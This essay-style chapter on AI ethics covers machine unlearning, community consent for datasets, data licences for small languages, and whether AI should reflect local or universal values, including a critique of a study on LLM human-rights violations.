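Deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. FHIBE's consent form stated that withdrawal could not affect software that others had already derived from participants' data.

Developers can remove a person's influence completely by retraining the model without that person's data, but this is expensive for a large model. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2019, in which the developer divides the data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers. With ten parts, the developer has to retrain only one model when one person withdraws. But if ten people withdraw and each is equally likely to be in any part, the developer will have to retrain 65% of the models on average (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

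Other methods adjust the finished model to make it forget, which is quicker but less reliable. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that language models treated this way retained about 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and that compressing the models to save memory raised this to 83%.

Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete face recognition models developed with users' pictures. Such orders work when a regulator knows who trained which model, but they work less well for public datasets, because copies spread. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other collections and found that the creators of seven had withdrawn them, but such datasets often continue to circulate in altered forms.

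FHIBE will soon provide a test of this. The dataset moved to Mozilla Data Collective in 2026, and Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended the licence of everyone who had downloaded it earlier and requires them to delete their copies. Sony knows who they are but cannot check their computers to confirm that the copies are gone.

The right to withdraw is also worth more to some people than to others. Removing one picture from the billions used to train a model would leave the model nearly the same. But a speech system for a small language may depend on a single collection, so a community that can withdraw the whole collection has bargaining power if it acts before training starts.

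### Who signs for a community?

Individual consent may not protect a group from harm. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of several San men from Namibia, each of whom had agreed. San leaders objected that nobody had consulted them, although the results revealed information about all San people. In 2017 the South African San Institute and San councils published a code that asks researchers to go through the community's own institutions first.

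The San had councils, and Te Hiku has ties to the Māori tribes of its region, though it cannot speak for every Māori person. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no single body represents them all. A university or company will probably sign any licence for Swahili data, and it may be much better at negotiating benefits than at passing them on. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how "brokers" arrange participation between developers and communities and manage differences in power. Brokers paid by the developer have an obvious reason to reach an agreement.

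Requiring signatures from both the community's institution and each speaker would prevent some abuses. The institution could refuse a use that endangers the whole community, and each speaker could keep their own voice out of the dataset even if the institution agreed. The requirement would not settle who chooses the institution, or whether women or speakers of a minority dialect have any say in it.

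### Do restrictive licences hold small languages back?

A developer who wants to support 100 languages may skip the five whose data owners require a negotiation. Speakers of those five would then have worse speech recognition, and other researchers could not check or improve on the work. Free data has clear advantages, since a student in Accra can use it without hiring a lawyer.

Te Hiku's system shows that a community can restrict its data and still have good technology, but few communities have a broadcaster with its own engineers. Nobody has compared similar languages under open and restrictive licences, so it is unknown how much restrictions hinder the development of technology. The African licences are meant to reduce this effect by leaving access nearly free for local users.

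A licence also binds only those who need the data it covers. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That was more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori. A strict licence may therefore stop a careful university researcher but have little effect on a company that collects recordings elsewhere.

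### Refusing to be counted

In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against including more Black people in face recognition data, because he expected the police to use any improvement against Black Americans. On this view, people should question a system's purpose before asking for it to be equally accurate for everyone. A system that identifies Uyghurs for the police, for example, harms them more as it becomes more accurate.

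Refusing to be included in a dataset gives people only limited protection. A face recognition system has a training set, from which it learns to compare faces, and a gallery, the pictures it searches for a match. Someone who stays out of the training set can still be in the gallery if the police have their driving licence photo. If a whole group stays out of the training set, the system may confuse the group's members with one another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many systems wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The next year, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. If a group withholds its data but the police keep using the system, more such arrests could follow.

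Being left out of a dataset can harm people outside policing too. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese. Its software also handled the language badly. Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, spread on the site before the army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017. Better Burmese language data could have helped Facebook find and remove the hateful posts, though it would not have been enough to prevent the expulsion.

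The case for refusal is therefore strongest when someone else will use the system on the group and the group can block it. It is weaker when people want to use the system themselves, as with a health line in their own language. Xiang and colleagues also show that developers do not always need more pictures of a group to make a system work better for it. They tested three face-matching models, which were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced the gap to the greater variety in these people's hairstyles. A developer could improve how the models handle changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of this group.

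## Should every society's values count, and where are the limits?

Te Hiku's licence for its Māori recordings is based on the view that a community's values should limit what outsiders may do. Experiments on fairness cannot prove or disprove this view, because they show only that people disagree. One view of fairness may still be better than another, just as one side was right when nineteenth-century doctors disagreed about whether cholera spread through bad air or dirty water. Even if no moral view were better than another, it would not follow that all of them should count equally, because the view that everyone's values should count would be no better than the view that only an engineer's should. Agreement would not prove a view right either, since most societies once accepted slavery.

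An argument for including more people's values therefore needs a moral premise as well as a factual one. Four such arguments are common:

| | Factual premise | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People affected by a system notice harms that its developers miss | Developers ought to find out what harm they may do | Developers ought to consult the people affected |
| Legitimacy | AI systems apply rules to people who had no part in making them | People ought to have a say in the rules that govern them | Those people ought to have a say in how the systems work |
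| Domination | A few companies and states can impose their choices on everyone else | Nobody ought to have unchecked power over others | Everyone else ought to be able to challenge and limit that power |
| Reasonable disagreement | Thoughtful people hold different values, and evidence does not bring them to agree | Nobody ought to impose a whole moral outlook on people who reasonably reject it | AI ought to follow principles that people with different outlooks can accept |

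Someone who rejects a moral premise can accept the facts in that row and still deny the conclusion.

### What the people affected know

More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt. When the government wanted software to help it decide which ones to repair, the existing models did badly because they had been trained on pictures of smooth American and European roads. The government had to work with researchers to label pictures of local roads and train a new model, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Png (2022) argues more generally in *At the Tensions of South and North* that the people who suffer a harm have a practical understanding of what would fix it. South Africa's Smart ID card, for example, reminds some citizens of the law under which apartheid governments registered people by race, an association a foreign supplier could easily miss.

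In Coyne's terms, this argument supports treating people as a source of evidence but not giving them authority. It also gives no reason to ask them when the developer can discover the harm another way. People also do not always recognise what they are owed. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, quotes Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. For example, a woman who has never had a bank account may not feel wronged by a biased credit model.

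Knowing about a harm also doesn't make someone a fair judge between people. A villager may know exactly when a road floods and still want it repaired before another road that serves ten times as many people.

### A say in the rules

The Carnegie Endowment reports that 58% of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance in 38 countries and regions began in Europe and North America. Png puts Africa's share at 1.4%. If people ought to have a say in the rules that govern them, this imbalance is serious, at least for systems that nobody can avoid, such as a state's welfare database. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that people can choose not to use, but less so if schools and employers start to require one.

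Deciding who should speak for the people governed is harder. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they thought it neglected their concerns. These governments therefore had some influence, but their aims may differ from their citizens'. When Kenya introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court, arguing that it violated the constitution's guarantees of privacy, equality and non-discrimination. The Nubians are a minority who have long had trouble getting identity papers, and including Kenya's government in an international meeting would not have given them a say. In 2020 the High Court told the government to pass proper safeguards before going ahead.

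Png also describes a "paradox of participation", in which an organisation includes people from poorer countries in its meetings but does not change who controls the money and the agenda.

Having a real say does not guarantee that a person's values will prevail. Someone who would deny loans to women has the same vote as everyone else, but the law can still forbid banks from doing so. Including people is therefore different from adopting their values, and much of the dispute about limits depends on this distinction.

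### Power that outlasts empire

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) bases its case on coloniality, the patterns of power that survive colonial rule. It identifies three forms of coloniality in AI. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated decisions keep one group below another, as predictive policing can. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies profit from people who have little protection, such as badly paid data labellers. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules concentrate power and assets in a few hands, for example when rich countries write standards that poorer ones must adopt.

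One of their examples of exploitation is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They write that it tested its methods in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and that it planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates fit this account better for Nigeria than for Kenya, whose election came after the 2016 American election and British referendum. But a company that experiments where the law is weakest does wrong even if it never uses the methods elsewhere.

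People who want to decolonise AI can mean at least three things, which would lead to different projects:

- Decentring means no longer imitating the West. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o wanted to end the dominance of English in teaching, and a university with the same aim might build a Swahili model around questions that Kenyans ask.
- Adding keeps existing methods and makes room for others. A developer could recruit Kenyan raters for a model it already has.
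- Engaging critically means looking at the research from the position of the people with least power. A developer would ask who gains from the model before building it.

The argument from domination depends less on psychology than the other three do. Even if Kenyans and Californians agreed completely about fairness, a Californian company could still set the terms on which Kenyans use its product, and Kenyans could do little about it. The argument therefore supports giving Kenyans power over the company, however they use that power, but it does not show that anyone's values are correct.

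Critics who call a present arrangement unjust have to show that somebody has unchecked power now, because a colonial history does not prove injustice. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into the West and the rest, and against speaking for the oppressed. The division fits China particularly badly. Some writers call its digital investments in poorer countries neocolonial, while others see them as an alternative to Western domination. Taking power from a foreign company can also mean giving that power to a government that uses it against its own minorities.

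### Agreeing for different reasons

Gabriel starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even if philosophers discovered the true morality, they could not convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. A company that built that morality into its AI would therefore impose it on many people who had thought carefully and disagreed.

Rawls proposed that a diverse society rely on an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles on a limited subject, each for their own reasons. One person may oppose torture because life is sacred, another because the state has no right to inflict it, and a third because it causes suffering. All three can agree without giving up their religion or philosophy.

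It is unclear whether such a consensus exists for AI. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of AI guidelines and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Gabriel is cautious about this finding because companies wrote the largest share of the documents, few came from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia, and the terms have different meanings across documents. In the example of the 90 loans, a lender who approves only those who would repay and a lender who splits the loans evenly could both sign a promise to be fair. The consensus may therefore not extend to the choice of a fairness measure.

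Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. He expects them to want safe AI, some human control and perhaps special attention to the worst-off. Rawls's approach includes a wide range of views, but it assumes from the start that people are free and equal. Someone who believes in caste rank rejects that assumption, and a Rawlsian will exclude that view rather than count it as a reasonable disagreement.

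### Relativism, universalism and pluralism

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society. If a user asked a relativist developer's chatbot whether a daughter should inherit as much as her brothers, it would give the answer accepted where the user lives. The developer would have to choose which society's standards apply, which is difficult when the user is an Indian Muslim in Toronto. Relativism also makes reformers wrong by definition, so Ambedkar would have been wrong about caste for as long as most people around him accepted it. Relativism does not imply tolerance either. If a company's home society approved of imposing its values abroad, a relativist could not say that the company was wrong by any standard beyond those of the societies involved.

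Universalists hold that some moral principles apply to everyone, including people who reject them. A universalist developer might have the chatbot defend equal inheritance everywhere. Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian, proposed a short list of such principles that included human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But people can agree on general words and disagree about what they require. Coeckelbergh (2025) cites Rueda and colleagues, who point out that people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Developers can also mistake their own habits for universal principles. Universalism does not require the same rule everywhere, though. An auditor applying a ban on discrimination might check for racial bias in Chicago and caste bias in Chennai.

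Pluralists hold that several conflicting sets of values can be reasonable, but not that every set is. A pluralist developer would fix a small core of rules, such as not helping anyone cheat a daughter out of her legal share, and let answers vary beyond it. The information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro want people to find this core through dialogue between cultures instead of fixing it in advance. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible, so the chatbot might also explain what the daughter and her brothers each believe and where they differ.

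Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the core. Coeckelbergh doubts that governments will decide this through open dialogue while nationalism and war are destroying trust between them. He suggests they might accept a few minimal rules, because each would be worse off without any.

Supporters of the four arguments cannot easily be relativists, because they present their moral premises, such as the one against unchecked power, as true for everyone, including companies from societies that disagree.

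### When a widely held value denies equality

In World Values Survey data that Zhou and colleagues cite, 91% of respondents in New Zealand and 23% in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would usually not say that this violence is always wrong.

The arguments for inclusion do not support building such a model, because the arguments that give Tajiks a claim against a foreign company also give Tajik women a claim against their husbands. Women whose husbands beat them know about the harm, have to live under the rules of the household, and are subject to someone else's unchecked power.

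Political philosophers call this the problem of minorities within minorities. In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin accepts that some groups need special rights to preserve their language and customs. But she insists that anyone who claims rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, not only its elders or men.

Her main Indian example is a Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a general law against leaving people destitute. Many Muslims protested, partly because they did not want a court from the Hindu majority interpreting Muslim law, and in 1986 parliament passed a law that overturned the decision. Indian courts have since restored much of the protection. The case is difficult because the woman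 needed the court to protect her from domination by her husband, but the protesters could also object to domination by the Hindu majority.

Okin adds that unequal rights to leave affect people who stay. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife cannot, he has more power when they disagree. She also notes that countries have used culture or religion to exempt themselves from parts of the UN convention on women's rights, but not from the convention on racial discrimination. Governments seem to find culture a more acceptable excuse for discriminating against women than for discriminating by race.

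Some governments have also cited culture to argue against political freedom. At a UN conference in 1993, Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universal rights to mask diversity, and a Chinese spokesman said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Amartya Sen (1997) replied that about 60% of the world's people live in Asia and that no set of values distinguishes them from everyone else. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved urging respect for other people's sects. Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. In the 1590s, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should suffer interference over religion, while the Inquisition was active in Europe.

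These examples refute the claim that tolerance is foreign to Asia, but an old local precedent does not make a value right. Akbar also ordered the forcible return of a Hindu woman who had left her father's family for a Muslim lover. Sen argues more convincingly that the people whose freedom is in dispute are Asians, so the West's past crimes cannot weaken their claim to it. A dissident in Singapore would have that claim even if no Asian had ever written about freedom.

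In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong (2020) identifies two ways culture can be used as an excuse in AI. An official may say that the local culture has no concept of some value, such as privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as state intervention. But Wong also criticises supporters of human rights for neglecting culture, because people may interpret the same right differently or care more about the community than about individual rights. One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to check whether the person making the claim benefits from it and whether the people harmed can safely disagree.

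### Do less Western models violate more rights?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the same conflict arises in language models. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. To measure how WEIRD each model was, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's and compared that ranking with the countries' scores on each of the five WEIRD traits.

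GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional documents. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judged it to be one. In the table's first row, a higher figure means the model's answers were closer to those of Western countries. The other rows give the percentage of answers judged to be violations.

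| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with being Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| ASEAN declaration (South-East Asia) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab Charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African Charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

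Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers rises as models represent more cultures. They report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to violate human rights, but that gap appears only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen's rate was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, the most Western model. Llama-3 was more WEIRD than Qwen on all five traits and had a higher violation rate under all four documents.

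The pattern also depends on the document. Across the ten possible pairings of the five models, the less Western model had the higher violation rate in eight pairs under the Universal Declaration, five under the Arab and African charters, and four under the ASEAN declaration. Chance would produce five. Under the ASEAN declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of the five models.

GPT-4's low rate may have little to do with culture. It was probably the most capable of the five, and OpenAI had put a lot of work into its safety training. BLOOM dates from 2022, and its base version was not trained on human feedback. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on more and less diverse data.

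How the answers were judged adds further doubt. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling disagreements, and found that the AI judgments were correct 91% of the time. If each model answered about 300 questions, GPT-4 and BLOOM differ by about 11 answers, while a 9% error rate would affect 27. Errors that affected every model equally would cancel out, but three of the models being tested were also judges. GPT-4's judgments may have favored its own answers, though BLOOM was also a judge and did worst under the Universal Declaration.

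The judges counted some answers as violations when the answers only described violations. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which is a description of political rights being violated. Other answers were plainly sexist, and they did not come only from the less Western models. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

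The study therefore gives little reason to think that more diverse data makes models worse on human rights. The survey answers from New Zealand and Tajikistan are better evidence of the conflict.

### Where to draw the line

Until 2019 Saudi Arabia's government app Absher let men decide whether their female relatives could travel abroad, and Apple and Google offered it in their stores. Many Saudis accepted the guardianship rules behind it. Gabriel separates people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about how others live. If a system simply adds up both kinds, the second can restrict other people. A man's wish for a reminder to pray is the first kind, and a man's wish to control his wife's passport is the second. Developers could distinguish the two in at least four ways.

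A company could treat human rights as a minimum standard that no local value may override. It would then refuse to build controls on women's travel, because they deny women equality and freedom of movement. Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls human rights an existing and flexible baseline for AI governance. Gabriel adds that people have defended human rights from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

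A floor of rights, however, overrides majorities and can be criticised as an imposition, since much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Okin thinks that its drafters had mainly men in mind. It protects people against the state, while many women are in more danger from husbands and fathers. It also leaves much undecided. Gabriel points out that rights against violence have wide support but rule out few actions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the declaration cannot replace ethics. It also cannot determine which applicants the lender with 90 loans should approve.

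Regional charters would partly answer the charge of imposition, because governments in each region agreed to them. The African Charter also protects the rights of whole peoples, which suits claims such as Te Hiku's better than a list of individual rights does. But governments themselves often want exceptions. The ASEAN declaration says rights must be considered in their national and regional context, and the Arab Charter ties equality between men and women partly to Islamic law. A Saudi woman who objected to Absher might get less help from the Arab Charter than from the Universal Declaration. The choice of charter also affects model test results. GPT-3.5's violation rate varied by 3.7 points between the charters, as much as the gap between the best and worst models under the Universal Declaration.

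A procedural test judges a value by how a community arrived at it rather than by its content. A developer could follow a local rule only if the people it restricts had taken part in making it and could criticise it without fear. The guardianship rules behind Absher would fail, since Saudi women had little say in them. The test allows communities to reach conclusions that outsiders dislike, but it is slow and expensive, and people who are used to having little may freely agree to an unjust rule. Someone who believes that men should decide for women will also reject the demand to ask women, so the test is not neutral. Where criticism is dangerous, no local rule can pass, and the developer's own values apply by default.

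Finally, a developer could protect each person's right to leave a system or contest its decisions. This requires less agreement about values than the other limits do, because a woman could use the right without first convincing her community. But she would have to find out what happened and complain herself, and perhaps face her family's anger. Leaving is impossible if the state runs the only system. Complaining can be almost as hard, because technology companies' regional offices often handle sales while the staff who deal with harmful algorithms work at headquarters, usually in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Nubian Rights Forum could challenge Kenya's identity system because it had lawyers, a constitution that protected equality, and judges willing to rule against the government.
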